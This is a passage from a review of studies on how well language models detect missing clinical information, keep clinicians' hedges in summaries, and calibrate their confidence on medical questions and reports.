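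The pattern was different in the determinable cases, where the models rejected 8 of 21 wrong answers and only 14 of 193 right ones. Of the answers they rejected, 36% were wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Half of those rejections came from Llama 4 Maverick, so the figures are fragile. On a second look, the models seem to have favoured definite answers over abstentions, whether or not abstaining was right. This would explain both results, because the right answer to an undeterminable case is always "Unable to determine", while many of the errors on determinable cases were needless abstentions.

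### More reasoning and newer models

ClinDet-Bench has a weakness that its developers later identified. They had made the incomplete cases by removing facts step by step, so the undeterminable cases also tended to contain the least information. A model could do well by abstaining whenever a description seemed to contain little information.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, separated the number of missing items from whether the answer could be determined. They built 120 pairs of cases from 15 scoring systems. Each pair had one determinable and one undeterminable case with the same number of missing items. The model had to pick the determinable case, so guessing would be wrong half the time. They then added one relevant fact to one case in each pair without changing whether either case was determinable. The table shows error rates for three of the five models.

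| Model and reasoning setting | Original pairs | Fact added to determinable case | Fact added to undeterminable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.342 | 0.233 | 0.525 |
| GPT-5.5, maximum | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, none | 0.425 | 0.358 | 0.525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, off | 0.342 | 0.225 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, on | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.242 |

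GPT-5.5 was wrong on about a third of the pairs with no reasoning and on 2 of 120 at the maximum reasoning setting. A hospital that evaluates a model at one reasoning setting and runs it at a lower, cheaper one could therefore see very different behaviour.

The last column shows what the researchers call factor coverage bias, a tendency to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it. A case with more facts can still lack ones the answer needs. Two facts are enough for an 80-year-old with heart failure, whose CHADS₂ score must be at least 2. Three facts are not enough for a patient with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes if age and stroke history are missing, because the score could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Adding a fact to the undeterminable case pushed every model's answers towards that case, even with reasoning on, although the effect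 for GPT-5.5 at the maximum setting was too small to distinguish from chance. Irrelevant sentences of the same length had the opposite effect with reasoning off and little effect with it on.

If caveats follow the same pattern, models would flag missing data less often in a long record full of relevant findings, even when the decisive item is absent. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the models compared two cases and could not abstain. GPT-5.5's low error rate also doesn't show how it would score on ClinDet-Bench, both for that reason and because the prompt supplied the scoring rules.

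Another experiment from October 2026 used newer models and let them name what was missing. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. GPT-5.6 Terra (with reasoning off), Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not reveal how much evidence was hidden.

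The models did not all select the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was provided, Qwen's output still requested more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. These requests are not necessarily mistakes, since a diagnosis can remain uncertain even with a complete record, and the dataset has no labels for the right action. But their frequency clearly depends on the model as well as on the record.

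Yang and Wu also tested whether the information Qwen selected was more useful than information chosen at random. When Qwen requested more information, they had it select one hidden item from a list, and in a parallel run they revealed a random item. Qwen then gave a diagnosis more often after its own selection (68% against 57%, a difference that may be due to chance), but those diagnoses were no more accurate (65% against 67%). In the 81 situations where the selected and random items differed, the selected item led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. A model makes a similar selection when it writes a missing-data flag that names one absent item out of many, and in this test Qwen's selections were not clearly more useful than random ones.

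The option to ask did not make Qwen safer overall either. Compared with a version that could only diagnose or abstain, the version that could ask turned 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses into right ones or referrals, but it no longer gave 43 of 105 right diagnoses.

### Removing a detail or removing the right answer

Exam questions offer many more cases than scoring systems, but they have no rule for how much information is enough. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark from two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find and remove the details needed to reach the right answer. Each question had four versions: intact or with details removed, and with or without an added option to abstain.

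The researchers measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a list of plausible ones. A longer list means more uncertainty. In one version, each option's score is one minus the probability the model gives it, and the list includes every option that scores at or below a cut-off. The researchers used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off at which the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, then applied it to the rest. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, a model that gave four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 would list only the first two, because the others have probabilities below 0.2.

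Removing key details lengthened the lists only slightly, while adding the abstention option lengthened them much more. Uncertainty and abstention rose most when the questions both lacked key details and offered the option to abstain. Worked examples and step-by-step prompts made little difference. Machcha and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit way to abstain, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions to the general pattern.

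Part of this contrast may be an artefact. An extra option adds a candidate, so the list can grow even if the model is no less sure about the medicine. When a detail is removed, the remaining details may still be enough to determine the answer. Watanabe and colleagues developed determinability partly in response to benchmarks built on the assumption that missing information should always lead to abstention. Still, the weak response to removed details is a poor sign for missing-data flags, which have to appear when details are missing.

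Tahermazandarani and colleagues (August 2026) used 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. In their first experiment, they left the questions unchanged and added warnings of increasing strength. These ranged from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis, with a request for caution.

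The paper's abstract describes falling accuracy, but the results show almost no drop. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.83 with no warning and 0.84 with the strongest warning, while its average confidence went from 0.81 to 0.80. Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the steady confidence as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But the warnings were false, since no information was missing, and a model's confidence should not change if its accuracy stays the same.

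The warnings somewhat reduced the share of all answers that were both wrong and highly confident. This share fell from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini, even though slightly more of its answers were wrong, and from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as a proper abstention and choosing any other as an error.

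| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong option | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 82.8% |

The row for Llama 3 can't be right as printed. The first two figures should add up to 100% but come to 95.4%, and the row shows the model being confidently wrong more often than it was wrong at all, which is impossible. The figures would be consistent if the model had chosen a wrong option 84.4% of the time.

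A more serious problem is that the experiment labels "insufficient information" as the correct answer when the question isn't missing any information. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the researchers remove "vitamin C" from the options. The question is still complete, and the accurate reply would be "none of these", but the model can only choose a wrong vitamin or answer, falsely, that the information is insufficient. The same holds for a question about a patient, because the experiment deletes an option and leaves the patient's details intact. A model that picks the approved answer is in effect writing a false missing-data flag. The abstention rates therefore measure how readily each model rejects a set of bad options, and are weak evidence of whether it detects gaps in a record.

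GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but was confidently wrong less than half as often, because its average confidence dropped to 0.69. It looks like one of the least cautious models in the table when judged by abstention, but the most cautious when judged by confidence scores.

### Making the gap visible

Most of the gaps in these experiments were unmarked. A hospital could instead mark each gap before the model reads the record. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested this in *Mind the data gap*, using real patients' laboratory results from a public hospital database and from Columbia University's medical centre. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 on the public data, for the probability that a patient would die in hospital, stay more than seven days or return within 30 days.

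One version of the prompt left out tests that nobody had ordered. Another listed them as "not measured during observation window". The researchers also tried each version with an added instruction to reason about why tests might be missing. They measured how these changes affected the predicted probabilities, but did not grade the models' written remarks about missing tests.

No version was best for every model. Marking gaps and adding the instruction together improved the calibration of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, for long stays but worsened its predictions of death. Including the instruction raised Qwen3 14B's calibration error by more than half. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit and smaller ones do worse, but the effect of size was not statistically significant in either set of patients. The clearest result was that the instruction worsened calibration for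 predictions of death.

The study also shows that a missing test can be evidence. Doctors order tests for a reason, and a simple statistical model predicted outcomes better when its inputs included which tests were missing. GPT-OSS 20B reasoned in a similar way about a 42-year-old patient with no lactate result. Lactate rises in severe infection, so the model inferred that the doctors had not suspected one, and it treated the gap as mildly reassuring. The inference is plausible, but it would be dangerous if someone had forgotten the test or if the result was in another file. The caveat "lactate not measured" does not by itself show whether the model treated the gap as a reason for doubt or as reassurance.

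In the opposite arrangement, the model marks the gaps for a person, which comes closest to the caveats that clinicians would see. May, Greß and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic letters about patients with advanced lung cancer. On clean letters, the model extracted 14 items per patient with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then altered 40 letters, adding a typing error and one ambiguity or contradiction to each and removing one item.

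When the model extracted the data directly, the typing errors did not reduce accuracy. The ambiguities reduced it substantially, and the missing items reduced it even more. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because no reader can recover a value that the letter no longer contains.

In the second workflow, the model first listed possible errors and gaps, and a human annotator supplied a clarification for each. The model then extracted the data again with the clarifications in its prompt. This resolved almost all of the planted ambiguities and missing items. The annotator clarified only what the model had flagged, so the model must have flagged nearly all of them. This result is much better than the abstention experiments would suggest, possibly because May and colleagues asked the model to search for problems, whereas a model that is staging a cancer or answering an exam question has to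 detect them along the way.

High sensitivity was also easier to achieve here than in a hospital. Other language models wrote the letters, which lack the private shorthand and the contradictions between documents found in real files. May and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. Every letter had planted defects, and the published results include the number the workflow resolved but not the number of flags raised where nothing was wrong. A model that questioned half the sentences in every letter could have done equally well while creating far more work for the annotator.

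## Tests on notes with deleted facts or lost uncertainty

A missing fact is harder to find than a wrong one because there is no text to check. A reviewer can compare a wrong drug dose with the source, but to catch an omitted dose, the reviewer has to know that it belonged in the note and notice that it is absent. A model has the same difficulty when it writes a missing-data flag.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, compared how well models find deleted and inserted lines in non-medical texts. They showed 14 models a text alongside a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71% on a score that falls when a model misses deleted lines or names lines that are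 still there. Models did far better when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 36% on deleted lines of code but at least 86% on inserted ones.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of a text as it produces each new word. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing in the text for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude's score on code rose from 36% to 65%, and its average over all three kinds of text rose from 67% to 83%. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a marker shows any reader where to look. Kobayashi and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they marked missing laboratory tests in real hospital data.

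Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and a clinician rarely has a complete copy of the record for comparison. Still, the models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for clinical use because a medical record may lack only one decisive item.

### Five hundred altered clinical notes

Unlike May and colleagues' study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models on intact documents as well as altered ones. It concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Developers often check these notes with a "judge", a second model that compares the note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They released the altered notes, the prompts and the results.

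These tests address a common problem. In a companion study of three commercial scribes, *One note in three* (2026), 31% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Three earlier audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes.

The team audited 98 clinician-written notes from public collections and found at least one clinically important discrepancy with the transcript in every one, most often a missing fact. Because the notes could not be treated as complete, the team had a model list the facts in each transcript, used further model checks to audit the list, and repaired the note to match. Seventeen of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. The team then removed one fact from each note. Two models from different companies verified that the fact was gone, nothing else had disappeared and the note still read naturally.

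Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed. One reason is that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. The final benchmark has 298 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement, each paired with its intact version. In some of the omissions, a fragment or full restatement of the fact was deliberately left elsewhere in the note.

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its intact version. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance, but each note is compared only with its own intact version. Hospitals never have the intact version, so for the second measure the judge is given one note and either flags it or doesn't, as in actual use. The false-alarm rate is the share of intact notes that the judge flags.

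The researchers tested eight simple judges, all using GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. The judges differed in whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. Their paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. On single notes, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

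Asking judges about missing information mostly increased both correct and false flags. With that request in the prompt, one yes-or-no judge flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission, up from 9.6%, but it also flagged 31.8% of intact notes, up from 8.9%. A hospital that prompts a model to be more forthcoming about gaps could likewise get many more caveats but learn little more from them.

These results depend partly on the model and its settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given one of the same prompts, caught about 20% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in a subset of the notes. Both models were still much better at detecting errors in text that was present. Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages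 to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both planted omissions and factual errors, but that task was different.

### Checking one fact at a time

The fix is to ask many closed questions instead of the open question "is anything missing?" A model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge then looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. For example, if the patient mentioned an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the judge checks whether the note records it. If any critical fact is absent, the system flags the note and names the missing fact.

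This pipeline caught 24.6% of notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The second method put the same procedure into a single prompt written by an automatic prompt optimiser. With reasoning on, it caught 36.9% at a false-alarm rate of 6.2% and cost about a tenth as much per note, but it returned only a score, with no explanation.

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to a simple judge's prompt while still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts can obscure a single omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In a subset of the notes, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with an omission, while a threshold on the average caught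 7.6%. These results favour written caveats about one important item over general statements about how complete the record is.

The pipeline flagged notes with an omission about nine times as often as intact ones. In Sadi and colleagues' study of factual questions, wrong answers were hedged a little over twice as often as right ones. If one note in ten had an omission like these, about half of the pipeline's flags would be correct. That estimate is uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on 3 flagged notes out of 112 intact ones. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.9% to 7.6%, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

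Fox, a physician, then reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which method had reached which conclusion or whether the note had been altered. Fox agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and covers only disagreements, and Fox designed the study.

The severity grades were less reliable. Fox graded ten facts that had triggered flags and at first rated only one critical. After reviewing them again with more context, Fox rated six critical and considered all ten clinically important. An independent clinician tested the grading scale on findings from the companion study and matched 9 of 12 grades exactly. Nobody outside the team has reviewed the judges' flags.

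#### Results on real notes

The researchers also ran the methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified failure.

| Method | Altered notes: omissions caught | Altered notes: false alarms | Real notes: omissions caught | Real notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Per-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
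| Single list-and-check prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Same prompt, cut-off reset for real notes | – | – | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Both recommended methods flagged far more notes of either kind. The benchmark notes were nearly complete apart from one planted gap, but real notes leave out many facts, some harmlessly. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged notes with a verified omission only 2.3 times as often as notes without one. The ratio was 1.9 for the single prompt and 3.1 for the simple judge. Resetting the cut-off restored the single prompt's advantage, but the team chose the new cut-off using these same notes, so it might work less well on other notes.

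Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study missed or set aside. In that study, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on how strict the review was. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission. In 34 of them, it named the same missing fact as the earlier review, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

When a deleted fact was still stated in full elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four. These omissions are often less serious because a careful reader can still find the fact, but the remaining copy is usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look.

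#### From reviewing a note to writing a caveat

A model reviewing its own note is in a somewhat different position from one reviewing another author's. If it overlooked an allergy while writing, it might overlook it again while checking. But it might also have some internal signal of its uncertainty, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models predict their own successes slightly better than they predict another model's.

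The judges also had the transcript, which contained the missing fact. A model that stages a cancer from a scan report has no such source for what the radiologist left out. It would need a separate checklist, such as the findings that the staging rules require. It could then check the report for the size of the tumour, each group of lymph nodes, the adrenal glands, the liver and the bones, and flag anything missing. Fox and colleagues did not test such a checklist. It would probably produce more accurate flags than an open request for caveats, but many would be for items that do not affect the stage.

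### Whether "possible" stays possible

Text can also keep a finding but lose its uncertainty. A summary that changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" both introduces an error and removes the warning. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested how often this happens in *Possible or Definite?*. Clinicians, not models, wrote the hedges in their study.

They collected 1,200 documents from hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 pairs of a finding and a phrase that indicates its certainty, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". It sorted the phrases into five levels:

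- certainly absent ("no evidence of");
- probable ("likely");
- possible ("may represent");
- indeterminate ("unclear");
- mentioned only as something to investigate ("rule out").

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b then wrote two versions of each document, a brief summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. They did this once with an ordinary prompt and once with a protective prompt that told them to add nothing and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives the range across the three models. The last two rows in each group cover only findings that the model kept.

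| | Ordinary prompt | Protective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary for a clinician** | | |
| Finding kept | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Became a definite statement | 38–42% | 24–29% |
| **Version for the patient** | | |
| Finding kept | 33–48% | 37–51% |
| Same level of certainty | 34–39% | 43–48% |
| Became a definite statement | 43–45% | 34–40% |

The models made only 1% to 2% of the findings they kept sound less certain than the source did. Just under a quarter of all the original findings reached the clinician's summary at the right level of certainty with the ordinary prompt, compared with 33% to 42% with the protective prompt. A good summary leaves out minor findings, so omitting a finding is not always a fault, but removing the hedge from a finding that remains usually is.

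The exact rates may be inaccurate. More than a third of the pairs are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which are not hedges. When two of the researchers checked 891 pairs by hand, they judged 82% correct. The published phrase list puts "possible" and "could be" at different levels of certainty. Du and colleagues don't explain how they determined the level of certainty in the models' outputs. If they searched for the phrases on that list, they could have counted "you do not have pneumonia" as a lost negation, because that wording is not on it. Such problems would affect both prompts, so the improvement under the protective prompt is more trustworthy than either rate.

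The researchers also asked Gemini how certain a short passage was about a finding, with the five levels defined in the prompt. It chose the right level in 78% of 500 passages, yet it preserved the level for only 46% of the findings it kept in ordinary summaries. The two tasks are not fully comparable, since the passages were short and covered the levels equally. But the effect of the protective prompt also suggests that recognition is not the main problem, because a one-sentence instruction can make a model more likely to keep the word "possible" without teaching it what the word means.

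In the invented lung-cancer report, the radiologist calls the subcarinal node "indeterminate". Suppose one model summarises the report and writes that the node is involved, and a second model stages the cancer from that summary. The second model would assign N2b and stage IIIA instead of N2a and stage IIB. Nothing in the summary would prompt it to add an ambiguity flag. A hospital that passes text through several models therefore needs to compare the final caveats with the original report. A clinician editing the summary could restore the hedge only if they noticed it was missing.

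### What probability a hedge conveys

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* ranks 42 hedging phrases common in chest X-ray reports by how certain they sound. This finer scale can show how much certainty a small change of wording removes, which a five-level scale cannot. The researchers had four language models compare pairs of sentences, with the name of the finding hidden, and choose the one that sounded more certain. They combined more than 34,000 comparisons using TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates game players from their match results. Six clinicians then compared 50 pairs of phrases and, on average, agreed with the models' ranking on 78% of them.

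To convert a phrase's rating *μ* into a probability *p*, the researchers used an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.089\,(\mu - 24.89)}}$$

Two radiologists set the ends of the scale by estimating an average probability of 0.17 for sentences with "less likely", the lowest-ranked phrase, and 0.84 for those with "most likely", the highest. The researchers then rated 2,066 uncertain findings in their full sentences, because context can change the meaning of a phrase. Hedged mentions of pneumonia ranged in probability from 0.10 to 0.87, so a system that records them all as "uncertain" loses a lot of information.

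These numbers measure how certain the wording sounds, not how often the patients had pneumonia. A radiologist whose "likely" findings prove correct half the time would still receive a high probability for the word. Measuring calibration also requires the eventual diagnosis.

Readers also differ about what a phrase means, so a single number for each phrase may be too precise. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities, based on surveys of how people interpret it. The curve for "maybe", for instance, could peak at 50% and fall towards 0% and 100%. When they calculate the expected calibration error, they split each statement's weight across several probability bins. With their example curve for "maybe", about 30% of the weight would fall between 40% and 60%, and the rest on either side. The method can also recommend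 changes in wording, such as replacing some uses of "likely" with "maybe" for an overconfident writer. Researchers could apply it to models' ambiguity flags, but they would first need to survey clinicians about phrases such as "staging ambiguous".

Missing-data flags raise a different problem, because radiologists often leave out findings that a diagnosis already implies. For example, a radiologist who reports congestive heart failure may not mention an enlarged heart. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* addresses this with expert-written rules for 14 diagnoses, which add findings that accompany a diagnosis more than 80% of the time. In 1,473 reports, the rules added 4,761 findings to the 14,049 that the radiologists had stated. If a model wrote "heart size not documented" about the heart failure report, it would be right about the text, but most radiologists would consider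 the heart size implied. The flag would be useful mainly for the minority of patients who have the diagnosis without the usual finding.

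## Confidence scores and hedging compared with correct answers

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can compare a model's expressed doubt with its errors on thousands of answers without asking a clinician to judge each one. Most of these studies ask the model for a confidence score, and only a few examine hedges that the model wrote without being asked.

### Asking for a number

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965. For each question, the models picked one of four options and divided 100 percentage points of confidence among the four. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

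The six most accurate models had a confidence gap of about 3 points between right and wrong answers, and the six least accurate had almost none. GPT-4o's gap was 5.4 points. Llama-3-70B's was 5.9 in the results, although GPT-4o's is described in the abstract as the largest. GPT-4o's gap was small compared with the spread of its scores, which had standard deviations of 14 points for wrong answers and 16 for right ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, its AUROC would be about 0.60.

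The same model can look too cautious in one study and overconfident in another. Omar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to divide 100% among four options, and its confidence averaged 63% while its accuracy was 74%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked it for a single score per answer, and its confidence averaged 91% while its accuracy was 78%. The questions also differed, but splitting the total among four options probably lowers the score of the chosen one, so readers need to know the prompt to interpret a confidence score.

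Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested newer models in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They drew 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question and then, in a second prompt, rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), both averaged over the specialties.

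| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

A low ECE doesn't show that the scores distinguish errors from correct answers. A model as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could match its ECE by giving every answer a confidence score of 95. Boie and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well the scores separate errors from correct answers.

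Boie and colleagues found that calibration varied by subject. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions. They also interpret an ECE of 0.10 to mean confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. That doesn't follow, because an underconfident model can have the same ECE.

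Tahermazandarani and colleagues' results show why the scores of right answers matter as much as those of wrong ones. With no added warnings, about four-fifths of GPT-4o's errors had high confidence, compared with a fifth of GPT-5's. But GPT-5's confidence averaged only 0.81 across all answers, so a cut-off that caught most of its errors would probably also flag many right answers.

### Scores on patients' reports and photographs

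Models may express confidence differently when they work from a patient's report. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, used 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. For each report, they generated ten questions a patient might ask and had GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance. This produced 12,000 answers, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10.

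Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded every answer. Its grades matched those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of 1,200 sampled answers. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the panel saw the model's reasons before settling disputed cases.

The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum score of 10, while GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9. Answers with a score of 8 or more were inadequate almost exactly as often as answers in general: 16.1% in both cases for GPT-4o mini, and 5.0% against 5.1% for Grok. Of 146 answers with a clinically significant error, 129 (88.4%) had a score of at least 8. (The abstract gives the number of such errors as 131, but the counts for the three models add up to 146.)

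Low confidence scores from Claude were rare but informative, despite the weak correlation between its scores and answer quality. The published rates imply that only about 3% or 4% of its answers scored below 8, yet those answers included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Ten errors are too few to rely on, but they show how a warning that rarely appears can correlate weakly with quality and still be worth checking when it does appear. The same could be true of written caveats.

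The models also had trouble conveying doubt that was already in the report. Their answers were fully accurate for 98.1% of questions about terminology but only 82.3% of questions about diagnostic confidence. For GPT-4o mini, the figure for diagnostic confidence was 62.3%, and its errors were often omissions. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that summaries tend to drop a radiologist's hedges.

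Confidence scores were no better for photographs. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with dermatologists who had reviewed the same pictures. Each model's confidence in its first-choice diagnosis was nearly constant from case to case and correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18). When Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated its confidence five out of five, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini.

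### Token probabilities

A model generates its confidence score as text. Researchers can instead use the probabilities from which the model generates its answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it answers "B" to a multiple-choice question after assigning 0.70 to "B", 0.25 to "C" and the rest to other options. The token probability of the answer is 0.70, even if the model then states a different confidence.

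In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence scores with token probabilities as predictors of correct answers. They tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The stated scores were almost all above 80 and were multiples of five. Their AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. (The abstract gives slightly different figures, 0.52 and 0.68.) Token probability did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

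In the table, a score below a cut-off counts as an error flag. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each signal using these same questions, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

| Model and signal | AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 0.70 | 74% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, token probability | 0.87 | 87% | 21% | 34% |
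| GPT-4, stated confidence | 0.61 | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4, token probability | 0.82 | 83% | 29% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-70b, stated confidence | 0.58 | 28% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1-70b, token probability | 0.84 | 90% | 34% | 41% |

GPT-4o had the best signals but lower flag precision than the other two models because it made fewer errors. For Llama, the two signals had about the same precision, but token probability caught three times as many errors as the other signal.

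The cut-offs for token probability were often extreme. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best cut-off rounded to 100%, so even a probability of 99% could be a warning. A clinician who saw "99%" on the screen would find it reassuring, so the software could instead apply the cut-off and show only the resulting flag.

Token probabilities are also sometimes unavailable. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their providers did not supply these probabilities at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

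Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in a written report than in a multiple-choice answer. An answer of *n* tokens has *n* probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which researchers have to combine. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Different Questions, Different Models*, tried two common ways, the average probability and the negative log-likelihood:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t$$

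A low average token probability or a high negative log-likelihood (NLL) suggests uncertainty, but both measures count every token, including ones that only affect the phrasing. In the invented staging report, the model could split its probability between "lymph node" and "node" while assigning nearly all of it to one stage, or the reverse.

### Agreement across repeated answers

The other main alternative is to ask the same question several times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and see how often they agree. If seven of ten answers are "stage IIB", the agreement is 70%. Entropy also takes account of how the other answers are spread. With *q*ₖ as the share of answers that give conclusion *k*,

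$$H = -\sum_{k} q_k \log q_k$$

Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero. Seven answers of IIB and three of IIIA have an entropy of 0.61, using natural logarithms. With seven of IIB, two of IIIA and one of IV, the entropy rises to 0.80, although the agreement is still 70%. For free text, researchers first have to group the answers that mean the same thing, and they often use another model to do this.

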